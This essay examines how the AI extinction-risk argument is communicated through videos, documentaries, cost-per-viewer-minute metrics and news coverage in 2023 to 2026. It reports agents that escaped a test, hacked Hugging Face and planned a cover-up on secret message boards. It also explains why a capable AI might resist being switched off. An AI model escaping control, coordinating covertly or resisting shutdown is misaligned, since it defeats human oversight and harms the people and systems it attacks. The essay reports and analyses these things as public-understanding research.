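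The subject probably explains much of the first video's success. The BBC World Service also made a video about *AI 2027*, which did unusually well by its standards. A YouTuber called Mithuna covered the scenario and got about eight times her usual audience. These cases don't show how much of the success came from the story and how much from the skill of the people telling it, but three different teams did far better than usual with the same material.

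Viewers who disliked the 80,000 Hours video called it speculative or alarmist, or objected that language models are only "prediction tools" and could never become superintelligent. Matt Reardon complained that it didn't make an argument. A story can show an AI deceiving its makers without giving viewers a reason to expect that. The video's makers came to feel something similar. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote that their first two videos had been "circling around the central message". Their third, released in March 2026, borrowed its title from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was meant to correct this.

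In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), a group of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next series. They argue about whether the idea makes sense, so the characters can raise doubts that viewers are likely to have. The 27-minute film had about 507,000 views by September 2025. Another video maker believed it had cost less than $20,000, not counting Shepherd's own time.

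### *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. The film opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Its Hollywood distributor, Focus Features, described AI as "the most urgent challenge facing humanity". In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in.

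In the 104-minute film, Roher first interviews people who fear extinction. After his wife tells him to find some hope, he talks to people who expect AI to do wonders, then to a more mixed group, and finally to the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky appears, as do several of the field's best-known critics. There are so many speakers that each gets little time, and none can respond to the others. Some interviewees raise objections, but viewers have to work out which claim each objection is meant to answer.

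Most critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive and summed it up as a "balanced inquiry". Metacritic's weighted average of ten reviews was 65 out of 100.

Decca Muldowney and Emily Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, thought Roher's documentary was dreadful. Bender, whom Roher had interviewed for the film, is a linguist who has spent years attacking inflated claims about AI. The reviewers complain that he let himself be "buffeted" by one group after another and checked nothing. He does not challenge a speaker who says that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. They also found the film's journey misleading, because some of the people he supposedly turns to for a way through the two extremes appear in clips from interviews already shown.

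They regard superintelligence as imaginary, so they were unlikely to like any film that took extinction seriously. They much preferred a rival documentary, in which Bender also appears. But their complaint about unchecked claims is fair, because giving optimists and pessimists similar amounts of time makes a film feel balanced without helping viewers judge who is right.

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 from 786 American cinemas in its opening weekend, or $822 each. If tickets cost $10 to $15, that is between 55 and 82 people per cinema over three days. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825, or very roughly 100,000 tickets. Even if everyone stayed to the end, they watched about 10 million minutes in total, compared with 84 million minutes for the *AI 2027* video by December 2025.

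The film reached Netflix by mid-September 2026. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in it, announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. Its announcement, *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), asks readers to share the film with five people and host a screening. It is much less clear how many people watched it. The film was not among the ten most-watched English-language films on Netflix's chart for 14 to 20 September, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most that many on Netflix worldwide that week. It was not available in every country, and it may have had more viewers in other weeks or on other services.

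The Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Doc* offers viewers who want to act a discussion guide, a report on laws and product design, and a movement built on seven principles, starting with the principle that companies should build AI safely and transparently. Yudkowsky, who also appears in the film, wants a worldwide halt instead. Roher did not end up especially optimistic. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), broadcast that October after a run of AI-driven hacks and other incidents, he said he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

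### The price of a minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. In September 2025 they started with YouTube, where figures are easiest to get. They proposed measuring "quality-adjusted viewer minutes", as follows:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

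Dividing the result by the cost of the videos gives a figure per dollar. The product of the first three terms is the time people spent watching. Creators supplied this watch time where they could, and otherwise Abramovitch and Chen mostly assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video.

The other three terms are judgments. Qa is audience quality, which is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. Abramovitch suggests it could be as high as a billion if the only viewer were the president of the United States. Qf is how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video, which scores 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person making the estimate wants people to hear.

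Abramovitch estimated, for example, that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of video on Miles's own channel and that the videos had cost $1 million, which is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles scored 12 for audience and 1 for each of the other two, so the adjusted figure is 12 times as high, or about 379 per dollar.

Miles then supplied corrections. He put the total at about 144 million minutes, including Computerphile, and thought he had received only about $300,000. His numbers give about 5,700 per dollar, fifteen times the earlier figure. Part of the gap arises because Abramovitch and Chen had counted Miles's unpaid time as a cost, at about $100,000 a year, reasoning that a project that is cheap only because its maker works unpaid will not stay cheap. Combining their cost with his minutes gives about 1,700 per dollar.

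The weights make a similar difference. Michaël Trazzi posts short clips about AI on TikTok, many of them from other people's interviews. Abramovitch and Chen first credited him with 18 viewer minutes per dollar, but by Trazzi's count people had watched 4.15 million minutes in 13 weeks at a cost of $26,000, or 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave his clips a combined weight of 0.1, which reduces that to 16 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi gave himself 3 for audience, 0.45 for getting the message across and 0.75 for the message itself, which multiply to about 1 and leave his figure at about 160. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also had data they lacked, including that 61% of his viewers were over 35. Nobody can settle which set of weights is correct, and the choice changes the result tenfold.

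Miles's score of 12 for audience rests on an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met nearly all of the 50 at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, or at a social event, and he accepts that this skewed the answers towards people already close to AI safety. He would also rather attract a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. That preference makes sense for recruiting researchers, but it makes the score a misleading measure of how well the argument reaches the public, which contains far more people like the developer.

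Qm causes a different problem. Someone who wants AI companies to stop could give a video calling for a halt a score of 1, while someone who thinks a halt would be a disaster could give it −1. For the second person, the formula would then count every extra viewer as harm. The formula is a way for donors to decide what to fund, and donors with different aims should expect different answers.

Commenters also disagreed about whether viewing time was the right measure. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. Abramovitch asked him when he had ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less. Drew Spartz, who runs a successful YouTube channel about AI, chose not to make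 short videos because he thought the people who make them have little influence over their viewers. He estimated that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short view than for a long one. The gap per minute must be smaller, since long views last longer, and advertisers pay for sales rather than changed minds.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels provide 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They compared this with a Super Bowl advertisement, which buys about 8 ordinary minutes per dollar, or 24 after a generous adjustment for its American audience. Much of this advantage comes from the weights. Before any adjustment, their figure for Miles is only about four times the Super Bowl's. The idea has nevertheless begun to influence spending plans. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to pay twenty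 people to make videos full-time for three months.

### What viewers went on to believe and do

People may watch a video to the end because it frightens them or because they enjoy disagreeing with it, so watch time can't show whether they changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works mostly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people who had seen its articles and some YouTube videos. Its founder reported in a comment to Abramovitch and Chen that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and did not change them back.

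He also estimated that the group's work had persuaded about 1.8 million people in total. That estimate is much less reliable because it depends mainly on newspaper circulation, which he thinks may overstate the audience. Unlike people surveyed about an article, who have at least looked at it, a newspaper's subscribers may not have seen it.

In May 2025 Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI through a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. Trazzi reported that the video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, or fewer than one for every 700 views.

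Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations talked about emailing almost throughout the video. That seems likely, but the audiences may also have differed, since people who follow a small channel about AI could be more willing to help than people who like well-made cartoons. Showing the two videos to randomly chosen viewers would separate these explanations. Sending an email also takes little effort, so a campaigner who wanted to recruit researchers might still prefer the cartoon.

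80,000 Hours has a far larger audience but much less evidence of its videos' effects. Messinger wrote in December 2025 that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed their behaviour. She guessed that an hour spent watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. The *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000 in total, or 11 cents per hour watched, which she considered reasonable value even at the bottom of that range. A reader who works in animal advocacy warned her that the animal movement had made many documentaries without clear evidence that they were a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed that her team had not yet found a measure of its impact. She had written that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what.

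## News coverage, from the 2023 open letters to September 2026

The extinction-risk argument is harder to present in the news than in a book or a film, because news has to be about something that happened. The argument is a prediction, and on most days nothing happens to confirm or refute it. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that the press favours events that take place between one edition and the next, so a newspaper will report the opening of a dam but not the years spent building it.

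People who want news coverage of AI risk need an event for reporters to cover. An open letter has a publication date and famous signatories, and a resignation has a person who gives up a job. Accidents and politicians' remarks are also news events, though campaigners don't plan them. But each kind of event also draws attention away from the argument. Reporters ask who signed the letter, what the employee had against the company, how the accident happened or whom the politician was attacking, and they can answer these questions without explaining why an AI might resist its makers.

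### The wave of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it or report on it without thinking much about extinction.

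Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March, he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The next day, people in the room laughed when a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Television viewers heard the bluntest version of his conclusion without the reasons for it.

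On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and he told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work. The story suited news coverage because editors could summarise it in a headline about the "godfather of AI". By the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

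*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles on popular English-language news sites. The articles came from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Articles focused increasingly on experts and political leaders, and they linked AI more closely with danger. The study covers news about AI in general, so it can't show how many articles explained the extinction-risk argument. It also ends in about May 2023, too early to show whether the increase in coverage lasted.

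The press relied on the industry for AI news well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

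### A lull and a revival

No major lab paused, no disaster occurred, and reporters had little new to say about extinction. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring, prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Newspapers covered both men mostly as part of a story about trouble at OpenAI. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

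Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September gave journalists something to report again. In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among those who signed it. Campaigners had planned and timed all of these events, but in the summer of 2026 AI systems began to cause newsworthy events themselves.

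That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. Late in the month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar break-ins, and in late August outside investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had planned the attack and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more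 than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

### Seven days in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gives a careful account of his reasoning. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

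Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that the company was working hard on the problem but still didn't know how it would align a superintelligence. According to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's announcement. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) reported the reply at 9.24 pm on Tuesday, San Francisco time, although Stanciuc dates it to the following day.

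At about 6:05 a.m. Washington time on Wednesday, Axios published *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, by co-founders VandeHei and Allen (2026). The story connected the posts to warnings that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given days earlier. Shortly after noon, the site added an explainer on P(doom), Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". If that figure comes from X's view counter, it overstates the number of people, because the counter can include the same person several times. The counter also doesn't measure whether anyone read past the first line.

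Most headlines used Hubinger's reply rather than Coxon's reasons. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reproduced the estimate accurately but left out "within the next decade". On a San Francisco news site, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) kept the decade but changed "more than 10%" to "10%". It also reported Hubinger's view that the current risk is low. The radio company iHeart put one story, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), on the websites of several talk stations, including 650 KENI in Alaska and Newsradio 600 KOGO in San Diego. The headline used "soon" to mean within ten years, and the story's keywords included "ai-assisted".

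On Thursday other specialists backed the warning. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quoted him under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although extinction is only one way that losing control could end. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning the same day.

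As President Trump left Dallas that Thursday, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered. He worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI", according to a Bloomberg report that Business Standard published as *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He thought America was about a year ahead of China. Bloomberg also reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. By Friday the coverage largely listed people's positions. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) set Trump's answer beside calls for limits from lab employees, American lawmakers and the European Union.

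On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of about 3,900 words arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

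Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei was not proposing to halt AI development, and he still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. He wrote that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

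Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026) recounts that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". *The American Conservative* reported the news that afternoon in Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). Also on Saturday, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described people discussing the end of civilisation at work and over dinner.

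Trump answered Amodei from his golf course in Ireland on Sunday. The News International's *Trump says 'very negative forces' are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026) carried his remarks in Pakistan. In Singapore, CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) explained that two Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction. When a president dismisses a warning, it makes news around the world, and reporters have to repeat the warning to explain his remarks.

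By Monday Trump was calling fear of AI a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), and putting it in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Trump assured the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over". He was still dismissing the warnings a week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Within a week, a disagreement about whether anyone can control superintelligence had become, for many Americans, a question of whether they trusted Trump.

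### Why this resignation spread

On the Thursday of that week, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people had been trying to raise the alarm about AI risk for years, but the public had not been receptive. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs changed that, and Coxon happened to resign next, with no idea of the reaction that would follow.

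The first reports support this. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the Associated Press's Wednesday story as published by MPR News, describes the summer's break-ins before Coxon's warning about superintelligence. Reporters covering Leike's resignation in 2024 had no such incidents to cite. Amodei, who had every reason to follow events closely, also said that the attack had helped change his mind.

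But Lambert's explanation can't be complete, because other warnings came under similar conditions. Cotra's remark about being halfway to a takeover came after the full story of the attack was out, and OpenAI's leaders issued their warnings only days before Coxon resigned. Neither had anything like the same effect. The July statement had more than a thousand signatories, but it came before most of the summer's revelations, and its request for "technical and governance tools" is hard to turn into a headline.

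Lambert's other explanation is that fear draws attention because it is "the simplest story, the one people cannot look away from". This helps explain why Coxon spread further than the July statement, but Yudkowsky had been saying frightening things for years. Hubinger's number wasn't new either. Amodei himself had given a 10% to 25% chance that AI would have a catastrophic effect on civilisation, and Ord had published his one in ten in 2020.

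Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. This sacrifice made it harder to accuse him of acting for money. But Kokotajlo had been willing to give up a fortune in 2024, and most people never heard about it.

Some of Trump's allies, including his adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts, suggested that the whole thing was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from AI models that anyone can download. There was some preparation. Coxon had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Kokotajlo the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to spread the word, but he considers this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected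 the result. Hinton's departure in 2023 had also begun with a newspaper interview. Preparation can explain the fast start, but it is a much weaker explanation for the 100 million views, since the July statement was carefully planned too and did not become famous.

Hubinger's reply seems to have been the new element. When an employee resigns over safety, the company can usually stay silent or disagree, leaving readers to wonder whether he is exaggerating. Hubinger, a senior colleague who still worked at the company, publicly agreed with him within an hour and a half, in plain language. Enough powerful people then responded to give reporters a new event almost every day, which kept the story in the news. One case can't show which of these causes mattered most. If the main one was that people were already prepared for the warning, later warnings should also spread widely even when nobody inside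 a company endorses them.

### Panic, diversion or long overdue

Karl Bode, a journalist who writes about technology companies, was furious with the press. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) describes a "foamy, hysterical froth" in media that depend on advertising. He notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and complains that the coverage left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". He fears that people will use AI to build bioweapons, attack power grids or deny patients health care, while American regulators are too weak to stop them. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the industry had persuaded reporters to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

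Bode is right that most stories repeated a frightening estimate without asking how Hubinger had arrived at it. His main correction is that software has not gained "human-level awareness", which he says the press told the public it had. But neither Coxon's warning nor Hubinger's mentions awareness, as the main news reports quote them, and the extinction-risk argument does not depend on it. Bode follows technology for a living, yet he came away from two weeks of coverage with the same mistaken idea as Marian, which is some evidence for his complaint that the press explained the subject badly.

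In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball also attributes the fear to the industry, calling extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The British figures from 2018 show how much influence companies had over AI news even then, and a firm may benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to end the world. It is harder to see what Coxon gained. Trump had the opposite suspicion, asking why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

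Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a more useful version of the criticism. He accepts that a race between a few unregulated companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and is willing to assume Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting Amodei decide how to slow the race, because Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. People can share this worry whatever they think about extinction. On the right, the Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) told Amodei to "shut up and dribble", a taunt that a Fox News host once aimed at the basketball player LeBron James, and called Amodei possibly the most annoying chief executive in the country.

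Andrew Sharp, who co-hosts a technology podcast, thought ten days of discussion had been "absurd and irresponsible". In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) describes AI researchers as clever zealots with little experience of life outside San Francisco, and says the public should treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He notes that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, thought its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. That is a fair point about false alarms, although OpenAI feared then that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text, not that it would cause extinction.

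Sharp also asked how an AI would actually kill everyone, which most news stories did not. He writes that launching a nuclear weapon requires several people, that making a bioweapon is very difficult, and that banks keep offline backups. A believer would answer that a superintelligence could trick or pay people to do what it could not do itself, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Readers of that exchange would at least know which step of the argument the two sides disagree about.

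Futrelle wrote in *The Nation* that the attention was overdue. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can assume there are more behind the wall. OpenAI kept confirming attacks that other people had found first, including one on RubyGems, a store of code that programmers everywhere use, which is a good reason for journalists to keep investigating. The attacks are strong evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that such agents could kill everyone. Unlike much of the coverage, Amodei was careful about that difference, saying that similar agents with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

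The press may have been both late and bad at explaining the argument. By Thursday the Associated Press had expanded its story, which Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The new version added Bernie Sanders's support for Coxon, a warning from the United Nations' human rights chief, and the suspicion that talk of doom is marketing, which Coxon denied. It quotes his prediction that AI systems will "acquire real power and resources", but doesn't explain why they would. It could have said in one sentence that power and resources help with almost any goal.

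## Explaining the argument or starting from what listeners believe

A news story gives every reader the same explanation, if it gives one at all. Someone talking to a single listener can find out what that person already thinks, and campaigners disagree about how much to use that information.

One approach is to assume that listeners lack information and explain the extinction-risk argument as clearly as possible. If people are calm because nobody has told them how engineers train AI systems, or why a capable system might resist its makers, telling them should change their minds. The other approach is to ask listeners what they believe, then answer their objections or build on something they already care about. Its supporters think that listeners doubt the argument for different reasons, so no single explanation can answer them all.

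Some evidence suggests that listeners lack information. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs. But the first result could arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the second may not apply to people who wouldn't choose to attend such an event.

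Writers can't ask their readers what they believe, so they have to guess which objections to address. Yoshua Bengio did this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay that goes through the common ones. A reader may have an unusual doubt that the essay doesn't cover, or may have to read through other objections to find their own.

### "We could just switch it off"

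Suppose Marian thinks the danger comes from computers that resent us. She stops at a campaigner's stall and asks why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI.

The campaigner explains that almost any goal is easier to reach if you keep running, so a very capable AI would have a reason to stop us from switching it off, whatever we'd asked it to do. He says it could copy itself onto other computers, or behave perfectly until we depended on it. Marian says she sees, and adds that the AI wouldn't want to die.

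His answer was correct and short, but Marian has fitted it into what she already believed, and she leaves more certain that the computers have feelings. A listener who is sure that computers have no feelings might make the same mistake and draw the opposite conclusion, that a machine that can't mind being switched off won't resist.

Now suppose he asks her what she imagines happening. Marian describes a technician who sees the computer misbehaving and pulls out the plug. "How would the technician know?" he asks. She thinks it would be obvious. "Last summer some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company," he says. "They'd planned it on secret message boards they built themselves. When would you have pulled the plug?" Marian considers this and says somebody should watch them more closely.

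This time the campaigner has found the assumption behind the listener's objection, that someone would notice in time, and she has drawn a sensible conclusion. But she still doesn't know why an AI would resist, and she may think better monitoring would solve the whole problem. The campaigner never learned about the resentful computers because her answer didn't mention them. A campaigner who follows the listener's concerns can easily miss the parts of the argument she hasn't thought to question. Asking can also backfire with people who have no opinion yet, since they may make one up on the spot and then feel obliged to defend it.

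### The reasons doubters give

Specialists have answered the off-switch objection many times, but few doubters raise it. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults about that year's one-sentence statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, each of whom could give several reasons.

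| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
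| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "they don't experience actual emotion" |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

About 30 people said that humans would stay in control, and one of them did not see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". A campaigner who explained instrumental convergence to everyone on the list would therefore be addressing an objection that most of them had not raised.

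The most common complaint was about the comparison with other dangers. Many people thought it absurd to rank AI with nuclear war, and others named climate change, which the statement had left out. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely to put other problems first (43.3%) than older respondents (27.8%). People who made this complaint may still think AI is dangerous, and could react quite differently to a warning that made no comparison.

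People who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of AI in 2023 as reason enough not to worry. One couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. They rarely explained why AI would stay weak, or why there would be time to act once it became more capable. Explaining the argument might make this objection less common. The break-ins of 2026 probably already have, but nobody has repeated the study to check.

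The percentages are only a rough guide. Rethink Priorities recruited people online and did not weight the answers to match the population. Its researchers also warn that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing. If so, a listener may raise another objection after a campaigner has answered the first.

### Simple versions, analogies and films

Most people will not sit through Carlsmith's six premises, so anyone who explains the argument has to shorten it. The forum post *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (Yud is Yudkowsky) criticizes people for often doing this by cutting words without thinking about what a newcomer needs. It uses two examples from AI Impacts' list of arguments. One summary packed so many new ideas into a single line that a newcomer could understand every word and still miss the point. The post's replacement starts from something familiar: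 people used to understand the technology they built, whereas engineers now often have no idea why an AI system behaves as it does.

Another example is a poster for the campaign group Pause AI, which was meant to show that general AI can do many kinds of task. The author's partner thought it meant "an AI which makes a chess AI". The designer had kept a true detail, that general AI could build other AIs, and it distracted from the main point.

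One reader of the post, a drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights, guessed that of the hundred or so people he regularly dealt with, ten would understand even the improved versions if they spent 20 seconds on them. The author had not tested any of the rewrites either, but offers a useful check, which is to imagine asking the listener to explain the argument back. A campaigner at a stall can actually ask, and Marian's answer would have revealed her mistake.

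Analogies can make an explanation much shorter because the listener already knows part of it. AI Impacts' list compares humans building AI to orangutans inventing humans, and asks whether the orangutans should have felt safe. The post's author found this bizarre and preferred the plainer question of whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. Some readers liked the original question because it reminds people that they are the ones inventing AI. Others expected most listeners to reply that orangutans can't invent anything.

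Both versions show that a species can lose control of its future to a cleverer one that doesn't hate it. A listener could also draw the comforting conclusion that humans would end up in a reserve, since chimpanzees still exist and some people work hard to protect them. One reader rejected the comparison altogether, saying that apes evolving into humans had almost nothing in common with companies training AI.

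Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution to make a different point, that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. This is one of the hardest steps to explain without an example. But the analogy may lead listeners to think that AI must have an animal's urge to survive and compete, which the argument doesn't require. Listeners may also point out that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a model and retrain it. That is a serious objection, and campaigners who use the analogy should be ready for it.

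The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, in 2003. It is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Marian could learn from this that a machine can kill people without resenting them. But she might conclude that the danger comes from a silly instruction taken literally, and that careful wording would prevent it. That reading also invites Thorstad's objection that today's chatbots wouldn't interpret an instruction that way. The story leaves out goals that training produces by accident, which worry proponents more.

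Films get the idea across even faster. Almost anyone who hears *The Terminator* (1984) mentioned will understand that machines might escape human control, but they will also think of hatred, metal skeletons and a war that people can win. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is much closer to the argument. Its computer, HAL, kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. But the surviving astronaut then disconnects HAL, which is unhelpful to campaigners because it seems to confirm that people could just switch off a dangerous AI.

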